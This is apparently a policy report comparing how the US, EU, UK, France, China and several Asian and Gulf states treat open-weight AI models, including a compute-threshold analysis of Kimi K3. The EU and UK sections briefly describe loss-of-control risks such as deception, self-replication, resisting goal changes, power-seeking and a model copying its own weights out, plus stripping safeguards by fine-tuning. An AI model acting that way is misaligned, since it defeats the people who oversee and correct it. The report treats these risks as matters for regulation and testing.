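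Requiring a licence to publish weights would also raise a free-speech objection under the First Amendment, because American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people ask permission before they publish. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. A developer could argue that publishing them shares knowledge, much as publishing scientific data does. The government could answer that nobody reads billions of numbers, and that weights work more like a part of a machine. Vagle recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections either way. In other fields these have meant narrow criteria, quick decisions and prompt court review, and an unpublished letter to a single company offers very little of that.

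Restricting Chinese models would require a different law, because an American who downloads one is importing technology. Harvard Law Review discusses Executive Order 13873, which was designed for imports and concerns foreign adversaries who exploit weaknesses in American information technology. The order relies on an emergency powers law that does not let the president restrict "informational materials". In a lawsuit filed on 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech argued that this limit protects access to Fable, a closed model. If a court agreed, developers could make the argument at least as strongly for weights that anyone can download.

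Even a ban that survived in court would leave existing copies in place. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would apply to an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, to a start-up that has improved one, or to an altered version hosted in Europe. Altered versions are common, and the National Law Review reports that roughly 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen models. Once developers in different countries have fine-tuned a Chinese model several times, it may be hard to say whether it still counts as Chinese.

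On 4 November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Brookings objects that a ban would invite retaliation and give American companies less reason to innovate.

### What the government can still reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, "but only at the right chokepoints". The same reasoning applies to the government's other powers, and the table lists four points where officials could use them.

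| Target | What officials could do | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Government procurement | Stop agencies from buying or using a model | Private users |
| Cloud hosting | Forbid American companies to host the model | Private copies and foreign hosts |
| App stores | Remove a Chinese developer's chatbot | The weights, and other companies' apps built on them |
| Named companies | Restrict their supplies or their business with Americans | Models they have already published |

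Procurement is probably the simplest of these legally, because a government has wide freedom to choose what it buys. Trump has already used this power against Anthropic, an American developer of closed models. In February 2026 he ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. National Law Review notes that a court blocked parts of the action a month later, so the power has limits. An equivalent order against Chinese open weights would also have to specify whether agencies could use American products built on them.

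A ban on hosting would affect far more people, because it would take Chinese models away from the many American firms that run them through cloud companies, even if downloading remained legal. It would do less to stop a capable attacker, who could rent computers abroad. So it would shield American developers from competition more reliably than it would prevent catastrophic misuse.

In 2024, Congress passed a law that penalised app stores for distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The same approach could work against a Chinese chatbot that sends Americans' conversations to servers in China. But removing the DeepSeek app from American phones would not affect DeepSeek's published weights. An American company could run those weights on its own servers and offer an app that sends nothing to China.

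The Entity List names foreign companies and other bodies that Americans need a licence to supply with controlled goods. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American chips and train its next model, but Americans could still use Kimi K3. Sanctions could go further and forbid Americans to do any business with Moonshot. Both measures fit the administration's complaints, since Kratsios has also accused Moonshot of acquiring advanced Nvidia chips illegally. Bessent threatened to use the Entity List, but S&P Global reported in mid-July that Kessler's bureau had not added anyone to it since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008.

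### Bills in Congress

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would encourage American open models and would not ban Chinese ones. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152*, a page that tracks the bill, lists it as introduced on 27 August 2026. Five days later, a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it and sent it to the full committee, according to a statement from the bill's sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026). That is the latest confirmed step. The bill would still need approval from the full committee, the House and the Senate before the president could sign it.

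Under the bill, the Commerce Department would identify what prevents people from adopting American open models and work with companies to remove those barriers. It would also assess models from foreign adversaries for censorship, weak safeguards against misuse, risks to Americans' data, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The department would publish its findings and compare the foreign models with American ones on adoption, cost, capability and performance.

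Evans's summary mentions no similar safety assessment for American open models, though their safeguards can be removed just as easily. The proposed comparison would show whether an American model was cheaper or better than a Chinese one, but not whether it was safer. Even so, a public assessment of misuse risks could give Congress better evidence, and advocates of a ban could later cite it.

The bill counts a model as American if US persons developed it and made it available. This definition is easy to apply to a model trained from scratch in California, but harder to apply to an American company's modified version of Qwen, the kind of model many start-ups use.

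Senator Josh Hawley took the opposite approach in January 2025, when he introduced a bill to prohibit Americans from importing AI technology developed in China. The proposals of July 2026 revived the idea. Such a broad import ban could cover open weights as well as commercial services. The No Adversarial AI Act, a June 2025 bill, is narrower. It would generally stop federal agencies from using AI from China and other adversary countries, but it would not restrict private users.

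The Remote Access Security Act, which the full House has passed, has got further than the other bills described here. But it concerns foreigners who use American technology remotely, and someone who downloads weights and runs them at home does not need remote access. Any of these bills not enacted by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

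## Statements and rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and France

The European Union regulates the developer's conduct, whereas American officials have little clear authority over published weights and China's new rules treat them mainly as exports. Since August 2025, any company that brings one of the most capable general-purpose models to the European market has been legally required to assess and reduce the model's dangers, whether or not it publishes the weights. Britain has no such law, although its prime minister in 2023 spoke more openly about human extinction than most leaders did. France must follow the European rules, but it fought to make them lighter.

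### What the AI Act means by systemic risk

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates general-purpose models most strictly when they pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote the legal definition, which covers harm from very capable models to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if that harm can spread widely through the products that use them. Systemic risk is therefore broader than catastrophic risk, since a model that spread discrimination across thousands of hiring systems might qualify without endangering anyone's life.

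The AI Act's preamble mentions catastrophic dangers, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves, and problems of human control. The Act's legal definition of systemic risk does not mention extinction. In a September 2023 speech, however, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted a warning from AI researchers and executives that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority.

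A model enters the category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capability is hard to measure, the law presumes that a model meets the first condition once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the level in Biden's 2023 order. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still had the 10^25 figure on 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus amendments.

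The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training hasn't started. It can argue that the model is an exception, for example because it is much weaker than the best models despite the computing power used to train it. But it can't argue that safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission's guidelines treat them as a way to manage the risk, not as grounds for an exception. This matters especially for open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

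Once a model is in the category, its developer must evaluate it, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties apply regardless of marginal risk. An open model could use more than 10^25 operations in training and still add nothing to what people can already download, though its developer might then persuade the Commission that it is not among the most advanced.

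### Why the open-source exemption lapses

Providers of general-purpose models, dangerous or not, have four basic duties: to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two. Foreign providers of such models also don't have to appoint a representative in the Union. The last two duties still apply, because published weights reveal little about the training data.

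The Act's definition of open source is looser than the strict one in one respect, because a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but not the training data or the code. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, alter and pass on the model for free. The European Commission interprets this as ruling out licences that forbid commercial use or require companies with very many users to get extra permission. Meta's Llama licences require such permission, so those models are open-weight but do not count as open-source under the Act. The Commission does accept proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger the public, provided they don't single out particular groups.

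The open-source exemption ends when a model has systemic risk. This limit follows from the Commission's argument for the exemption, which is that outsiders can already see in an open model much of what the documentation would contain. That transparency has no bearing on whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. The duties to evaluate a model and reduce its risks never had an open-source exemption.

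The Act makes developers responsible for the consequences of publishing a powerful model, a choice they can't reverse. This may discourage some releases, but the Act doesn't ban them.

### How the Code of Practice treats loss of control

The Act gives little detail on how to assess risks such as loss of control. Independent experts supplied some of that detail in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains that the code is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

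That chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible sources include deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking. The chapter gives loss of control the same standing as weapons, unlike the American Action Plan of the same month.

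The signatory must define levels of risk in advance, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and decide which it will accept. It then tests the model, usually with help from outside evaluators, and may go ahead only if the results fall within those limits. If they don't, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it. The obvious weakness is that each company sets its own limits, so one with a high tolerance for risk could follow the procedure carefully and still release a model its competitors would consider reckless, though the Commission can challenge its reasoning.

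The most important passage for open weights requires safeguards to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, and requires the signatory to take account of how it will distribute the model. A developer could comply by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, or by showing that the model is too weak to be dangerous even without safeguards. Complying would be much harder if the model could explain how to make a weapon and its only safeguard were refusing to do so.

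Incident reporting also covers loss of control, at least in part. Under the European Commission's guidelines, serious incidents include the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, Meta refused, and no major Chinese developer joined. Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission that their own methods are adequate. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. As a result, the Commission knows least about the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models.

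### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not fine a company that broke these rules. That changed on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported the next day. The Commission can now:

- demand information from a provider
- evaluate a model itself
- require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model
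- impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

Providers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" and encouraged companies to talk to its AI Office while they train a model. The guidelines containing this promise do not bind providers, and only the Union's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

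A recall would stop a provider from serving a closed model to Europeans, but it could not remove privately held copies of open weights. The Commission therefore has the most influence over an open-weight model before release, when the developer may have notified the Commission but still holds the only copy.

### Britain's move from safety to security

In a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted the summit at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak quoted the same warning about extinction as von der Leyen. He said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that people should not lose sleep over this at present. To address the risks, he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. He said Britain would not rush to regulate because a government can't write sensible laws for something it doesn't yet understand.

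That view fitted existing policy. A government white paper from March 2023 had left AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, guided by a few general principles. None of these regulators was responsible for frontier models as such.

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, repeated the idea but did not include a bill. By January 2025 ministers were talking mostly about growth. Keir Starmer, the new prime minister, adopted an AI action plan that focused on data centres, public services and British AI companies.

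A month later Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. The new name was closer to the Trump administration's language, and British ministers had just joined the Americans in declining to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

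Ministers' statements changed more than the institute's research, which still covered loss of control. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change. Two months after the renaming, its researchers published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It also worked with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, on experiments that filtered dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data of open-weight models.

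Even so, Britain still had no law on frontier models by the autumn of 2026, for several plausible reasons. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed a bill partly because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. Britain was also seeking American investment, and in September 2025 American technology companies announced plans to spend £31 billion in the country. Copyright was another obstacle. Musicians and writers, supported by many members of the House of Lords, wanted protection against AI companies that train on their work. Kyle decided to address safety and copyright together in a larger bill, which made agreement harder.

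The institute's success may have reduced the pressure to legislate too. Leading American companies let it test closed models before release, so ministers already have some of what a law might provide. But the companies can stop cooperating, and the institute can't block a release if a model tests badly. A law that applied only to companies based in Britain would also miss most frontier developers, although Parliament could copy the European Union and regulate everyone who supplies the British market.

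Open weights have received even less attention from lawmakers. Britain has no rule that specifically prevents developers from publishing them or requires developers to test them first. The government has used open models itself, and in July 2025 it announced a fellowship, paid for by Meta, for engineers to build public-sector tools with them. British policy is best described as permissive by default, since no minister has set out a detailed argument for allowing open release.

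### France, Mistral and the fight over the AI Act

French leaders usually discuss AI as a question of sovereignty. They worry that French companies, hospitals and armed forces will depend on systems controlled from Washington or Beijing. The American order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 is the kind of event they feared, and open weights offer some protection against such orders.

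France's other theme has been investment. In March 2024 an official commission recommended public spending of roughly €5 billion a year for five years. In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron hosted a summit in Paris, which France named the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called its own an AI Safety Summit. As host, he announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in AI in France, much of it for data centres, and promoted the country's nuclear electricity to the companies that would build them.

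The French government studies serious risks. Just before the summit, it set up INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security. INESIA links existing bodies such as the national cybersecurity agency and has no regulatory powers. But Macron has presented falling behind as the more pressing danger.

The policy gained a national champion in Mistral, which three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in Paris in April 2023. Within months, the company had published a small, capable model under a licence with almost no restrictions. Because a European company could now compete with American ones using open weights, French support for openness became hard to distinguish from support for French industry.

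Both influenced the final negotiations over the AI Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that opposed binding rules for the general-purpose models that AI products are built on. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would publish information about their models and at first face no penalties for breaking the code. They wanted regulation to concentrate on how people use AI. The European Parliament objected that this would leave the companies that build products responsible for defects in models they could not inspect.

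Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that kept binding duties and fines. Macron criticised it within days, warning that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced or invented. France withheld its support until early February 2024, when all member states approved the text.

France got part of what it wanted, but not self-regulation for the most powerful models. The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, exempts open-source models from some paperwork, and applies its heaviest duties only to models above a threshold. Mistral's published models were then far below that threshold. Other governments and companies had also argued for some of these points, so France was not solely responsible for the outcome.

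Critics attributed this to Mistral's influence. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and owned shares in it, campaigned publicly against strict rules. Less than four weeks after the member states' vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a new flagship model, Mistral Large, whose weights it did not publish. Some members of the European Parliament felt that the company had used the case for European open source to win concessions and then partnered with a large American company. The timing weakens the claim that lighter rules were needed to protect openness. But French governments have sought technological independence in energy, defence and space for decades, and would probably have resisted strict rules for a domestic AI company even without lobbying.

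Mistral has since published some models and kept others closed. It returned to a permissive licence for its flagship with Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. In July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act, but a week later the company said it would sign the Code of Practice.

### Kimi K3 under four regimes

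These rules treat the same file, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, differently. The American rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration has said it is rescinding, no longer applies, and China's draft export catalogue does not yet apply. South Korea's threshold is in force.

Three of the four depend entirely on training compute, and the fourth depends partly on it. A common way to estimate this compute is to multiply the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens (pieces of text, usually short words or parts of words), and then by six. The last factor is six because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to improve it.

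K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but it uses only a small part of the network for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* puts the active number at 104 billion, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) found the same number in the released configuration. The model's description does not include a token count. For its predecessor, the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reported 15.5 trillion tokens. If K3 had the same amount of data, the calculation is:

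6 × 104 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

This is about 3 per cent below the European threshold of 10^25. K3 would cross it at just over 16 trillion tokens, and developers often train a larger model on more data. If K3 was trained on 30 trillion tokens, which is an assumption and not a published figure, the total would be about 1.9 × 10^25, close to the 2 × 10^25 that ChinaTalk estimated in October for the most heavily trained Chinese models. The formula also leaves out later training in reasoning and tool use, which the European Commission treats as part of the same model's development. K3 therefore very probably crosses the threshold, but it would need 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as K2, to reach 10^26.

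| Regime | Threshold | Does K3 cross it? | Effect of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Very probably | No exemption |
| China's draft catalogue | 10^26 operations, two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking | Yes, on parameters | Weights already published fall outside the controls |
| US rule of January 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, closed weights only | Almost certainly not | Exempt at any size |
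| South Korea | 10^26 operations | Almost certainly not | None at this size |

In Europe, Moonshot would have to notify the Commission, evaluate K3, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and appoint a representative in the Union. The company is based in China, but the Act applies to anyone who supplies a model to the European market in the course of business, even as a free download. Moonshot could contest the classification. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) mentions a British test in which K3's cyber abilities were far behind those of frontier models. That result would help Moonshot's case, but the company itself advertises K3 as "frontier intelligence" and reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions.

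Even if K3 turned out to be just under 10^25, the Commission could still classify it on its capabilities. If it did not, K3's licence would probably still disqualify it from the open-source exemption. Willison (2026) notes that large businesses offering the model as a service need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* gives the threshold as $20 million in annual revenue. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include separate commercial licences for specific uses. The same clause could make K3 easier to regulate, since Moonshot has contracts with the big cloud companies that host it and might be able to end them if the Commission demanded a recall.

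The Act also has a gap concerning people who alter a model's weights. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who fine-tunes a model becomes its provider only in exceptional cases. The guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the original training compute. For K3 that is at least 3.2 × 10^24 operations, more than the roughly 3.0 × 10^24 that the same formula gives for training K2. Removing K3's safeguards would take a tiny fraction of that, so whoever did it would not take on a provider's duties, although other laws might apply.

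Under China's draft, a successor of K3's size would need an automatic export licence. The American rule would not have covered K3, both because the model falls well short of the 10^26 threshold and because its weights are public.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and its safety duties for the largest models start at 10^26 operations. On these estimates, K3 used between a tenth and a fifth of that. Moonshot's engineers also claim that K3's design turns computing power into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's. If that is right, a developer using the new design could match the capability of a model that took 10^26 operations under the old design with only 4 × 10^25, and remain below the Korean threshold.

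## Statements and rules in India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Gulf states

Most countries have no company that can train a model like Kimi K3, so their ministries and businesses use models from the United States or China. Besides misuse and loss of control, their governments worry that a foreign supplier may cut them off, or that they may fall so far behind that they depend on foreign suppliers permanently. India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia all fund sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build or run without another government's permission.

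The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, keeps an index of sovereign AI projects. Its *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Most of the new ones build infrastructure such as data centres. Governments that fund a language model usually release its weights or promise to. consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay by one of the index's co-authors, reports that 43 of the 50 language-model projects in an earlier edition had done so.

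These governments therefore both use and produce open weights. But about two-thirds of the models that countries have trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, and CNAS describes all of them as far behind the frontier. Publishing such a model probably adds little risk, so a government can do so without deciding whether companies should be free to publish a dangerous model.

### India

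India's main statement on AI risk is the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the IT ministry released on 5 November 2025. The ministry concluded that existing laws were enough for now and that, all else being equal, India should prefer responsible innovation to cautious restraint. It still listed loss of control as a risk, along with malicious use and threats to national security, and recommended human oversight as a protection.

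The ministry argues that without strong safety measures, "societal and systemic risks" might hold back adoption, so India needs an AI Safety Institute to do research, draft standards and test systems. This argument gives officials a good reason to test a hospital's diagnostic tool, because patients must trust it, but less guidance on a popular model that could also help a terrorist.

A February 2026 document from the Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, lists the principles behind this approach. One is that humans should keep meaningful control over AI systems "wherever possible". This is looser than China's stated principle that AI must always remain under human control, though neither government has explained how it would measure control.

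A junior minister, Jitin Prasada, told parliament in December 2025 that India's AI governance guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI, according to Lokmat Times' *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). The guidelines carry no penalties, however, so an Indian authority that wanted to stop a deployment would have to use another law.

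India has put more effort into building models. Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* lists the recipients of public support. BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, gets 1,058.52 crore rupees (a little over $100 million), almost half the total for the 12 projects, to build open-weight models that handle many languages, images and sound. Sarvam AI, a start-up, gets 246.72 crore rupees in computing support.

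The government had chosen the projects in 2025, before the American order of June 2026, although the article presents this funding as a reaction to that order. CNAS reports that both Sarvam and BharatGen showed models at the Delhi summit in February.

India has also been willing to use Chinese model weights, despite poor relations with China. In January 2025 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, which would keep Indians' data away from China.

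### Japan

Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Its full title refers to promoting the research, development and use of AI. The prime minister chairs a strategy headquarters, the cabinet adopts a national AI plan, and companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy. Officials may investigate harmful uses and give advice, but the law does not let them impose fines. The law mentions crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as dangers of improper use, but not weapons of mass destruction or AI that escapes human control.

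Officials had reason to think that Japan was using too little AI. A 2025 government white paper reported that about 27 per cent of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with about 69 per cent in the United States and 81 per cent in China. With use so low, a law written mainly to restrain companies would have made little sense to ministers.

Japan has left catastrophic risk to voluntary codes and technical advice, and used its AI law to promote the technology. As chair of the G7 in 2023, it led the negotiation of a voluntary code that asks developers of advanced AI to check whether their models could copy themselves or help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. In February 2024 it also set up an AI safety institute, which publishes guidance on testing.

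Japan also subsidises models through Geniac, a programme that helps companies pay for computing power. One subsidised model, Rakuten AI 3.0, was launched in March 2026 as the country's largest model. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that its configuration files showed it was a version of DeepSeek V3. Another Geniac recipient, Abeja, built its model on Alibaba's Qwen.

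This is a sensible way to save money, because a company that starts with strong weights can spend its budget on Japanese language and business tasks. Nobody in China can switch off the finished model. But the Japanese developer inherits any flaws in the original, including political bias and weak safeguards, and needs another Chinese release if it wants a better base. How much this matters depends on why the buyer wants a Japanese model. A hospital that wants to keep its records in the country may not care where the weights came from, but a defence ministry probably would.

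The Japanese cases also suggest that published counts understate the use of Chinese weights. The CNAS index lists projects built on Chinese models in six countries (Egypt, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates), but none in Japan. The index relies largely on what projects disclose about their base models, and it may not count a company's model as a government project when public money paid for only part of it.

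### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the only general AI law in these six countries that sets safety duties for the most powerful models. The duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet further conditions on how advanced and risky they are. Developers must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor for safety incidents, and report to the science ministry.

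The Act is much weaker than the European one. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The threshold is also ten times as high as Europe's. When the Act took effect, Korean officials reportedly said that no existing model met the conditions.

Korea's own industry is far from the threshold. SK Telecom's A.X K1, one of the largest Korean models, has 519 billion parameters and uses about 33 billion for each token. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, its training would cross the threshold after about 500 trillion tokens, more than 30 times as many as Kimi K2 was trained on. The safety duties could therefore one day apply to OpenAI or Google, but are unlikely to apply to the companies that the Korean government is funding to catch up.

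Those companies take part in a sovereign model contest. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams and gave them computing power, data and money to help them reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry drops the weakest teams after each round and expects the winners to publish their models so that Korean businesses can use them.

South Korea's ministry is stricter than Japan's about where a model's weights come from. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, from its competition because Naver's image encoder used weights from Qwen. The encoder turns images into a form the language model can process. Naver argued that using a standard outside component was normal engineering, but the ministry required teams to train the weights themselves.

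CNAS counts South Korea among the few places with working programmes for all three of computing power, models and data. The programmes still depend on imported chips. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 processors to the Korean government and Korean companies.

### Singapore

Singapore has no general AI law, but its government has taken catastrophic risk more seriously in public than most governments have. It funds an AI safety institute at Nanyang Technological University, and it brought American, Chinese and other researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research. The priorities in the resulting Singapore Consensus include research on keeping highly capable systems under control. In January 2026 the government committed more than S$1 billion to public AI research by 2030, with responsible AI as one of its priorities.

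Singapore's guidance for companies deals with loss of control in everyday terms. A framework for AI agents from January 2026 advises companies to limit what an agent can reach, decide who is accountable for it, and require a person's approval before irreversible actions. A bank could apply this to an agent that pays invoices. The framework is voluntary, and it says far less about what developers of frontier models should do, perhaps because Singapore has none.

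Sea-Lion, Singapore's publicly funded family of language models, is designed for South-East Asian languages, which large American and Chinese companies have often served badly. The national programme AI Singapore trained the first versions from scratch in 2023, then built later ones on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it added a version based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Homeland Security News Wire describes Sea-Lion simply as built on Qwen, which leaves out the earlier versions.

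Changing base models gives Singapore some protection if one supplier stops publishing, because AI Singapore can apply its data and methods to another company's weights. This only works while several suppliers publish good models, so Singapore has an interest in continued open release from both the United States and China.

### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body, was one of the first public institutions to publish large models. It released Falcon 40B in May 2023 and soon removed the royalties it had planned to charge businesses. In September it released Falcon 180B, which anyone could download. The institute trained that model on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon, so the United Arab Emirates relied on American hardware and an American cloud company to make it.

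The UAE has since used Chinese weights as well. In September 2025 the Abu Dhabi company G42 and a local AI university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. consensusdrift notes that the release came only months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, a huge data centre project with American partners. In January 2026 the university released a second version, built on a base model it had trained itself. Saudi Arabia's Arabic model, ALLaM, started from Meta's Llama.

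The Emirates kept their access to American chips despite using Qwen. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, with security and reporting conditions. American officials had earlier objected to G42's use of Chinese hardware, which the company agreed to remove before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. US officials seem to have cared much more about who could get American technology than about whose weights an Emirati model used.

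Open weights give the Gulf states only part of the independence they want. The US government can't withdraw Falcon, but it can refuse export licences for the chips needed to train a successor or to serve millions of users.

Neither the United Arab Emirates nor Saudi Arabia has a general law on frontier models. A 2024 UAE charter includes safety and human oversight among its 12 principles, and the Saudi data authority has published ethical principles for AI. Both texts are too general to show whether officials think a model could cause mass death, or what they would do if the next version of the UAE's Falcon model turned out to be dangerous.

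### How the June order changed the case for sovereign AI

Before June 2026, ministers who wanted a national AI model usually talked about language, culture, data or jobs. After the American order against Anthropic, they could also cite a recent case of a government switching off a product that people in their own countries were using.

Some Indian companies and government agencies had received early access to Mythos only that month, to test it for cybersecurity work, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate*. They lost that access immediately. Neehar Pathare, who runs an Indian cybersecurity company, called the result a "dangerous asymmetry of defence". He has a commercial interest in such warnings, but the point is reasonable. American officials wanted to reduce the danger of cyberattacks by keeping a powerful hacking tool away from foreigners, but they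 also took it from foreign defenders.

Indians drew different lessons from this. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the government began work on AI infrastructure under domestic control. Yadav (2026) argued in *The fable lesson* that an Indian rival to Fable would need more computing power than the country has and a chip industry that doesn't exist yet. He wanted India to bargain with its market, which is too large for any global AI company to ignore. That might persuade Anthropic, which already wanted to keep its customers, but it is less clear that it would persuade an American official who believed the model was a weapon.

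Mint's *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start* proposes a more modest goal than building an Indian equivalent of Claude. India would need only government tools that use Indian data, run in India and keep working whatever a foreign government orders. This looks achievable. According to Hindustan Times' *Sarvam AI, and India’s role in the future of high technology*, the state has already allocated roughly 38,000 AI chips, and 50,000 more have been announced. Leading American companies have hundreds of thousands each, so India can run useful models long before it can match the best. But a modest tool would not replace Mythos for a bank trying to find its vulnerabilities before an attacker does.

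Companies also used the order in their advertising. Lawfare quotes the Japanese company Sakana, which advertised its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". That same month, the State Department was enlarging Pax Silica, its bloc for AI and chip supply chains. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) describes the U.S. government's ad hoc decisions about who may use advanced models as an obstacle to that effort.

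Governments were already launching many sovereign AI projects before the order. CNAS counted 51 launches in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026. The order came less than three weeks before the count ended, so these figures can't show whether it had any effect.

### How China's October draft changed it again

Until the autumn, the obvious response to losing access to American models was to download a Chinese one. Meetings held by China's commerce ministry in July had already suggested that fewer Chinese models might be available, and Homeland Security News Wire noted that a Chinese standards body had begun drafting rules for how companies release and reuse open models. China's draft export catalogue followed in October.

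In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published that month, Vivek Chilukuri, a co-author of the sovereign AI index, considers what the draft means for other countries. He treats it as a potential shift in China's long support for open-weight models. If officials had applied only the draft's size test, however, it would have affected very few of the public projects described here. The table compares the Chinese models used as bases for these projects with the draft's threshold of two trillion parameters.

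| Model | Country | Chinese base | Parameters in the base | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | Japan | DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 34% |
| Sea-Lion, November 2025 version | Singapore | Qwen3 | 32 billion | 1.6% |
| K2 Think, first version | United Arab Emirates | Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 1.6% |

The outcome of the ranking test is harder to predict. A model can qualify by being among the world's ten most used, and small Qwen models are extremely popular, so Chinese officials could choose to bring one under the rules. The draft would not cover the weights in the table either way, because they are already public.

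A Chinese restriction would therefore take effect more slowly than the American one did. Fable stopped working for its users within a day, but a country that has downloaded Qwen can run it indefinitely. The country could lose access to the next version, and after a few years the old model may be too weak to be of much use.

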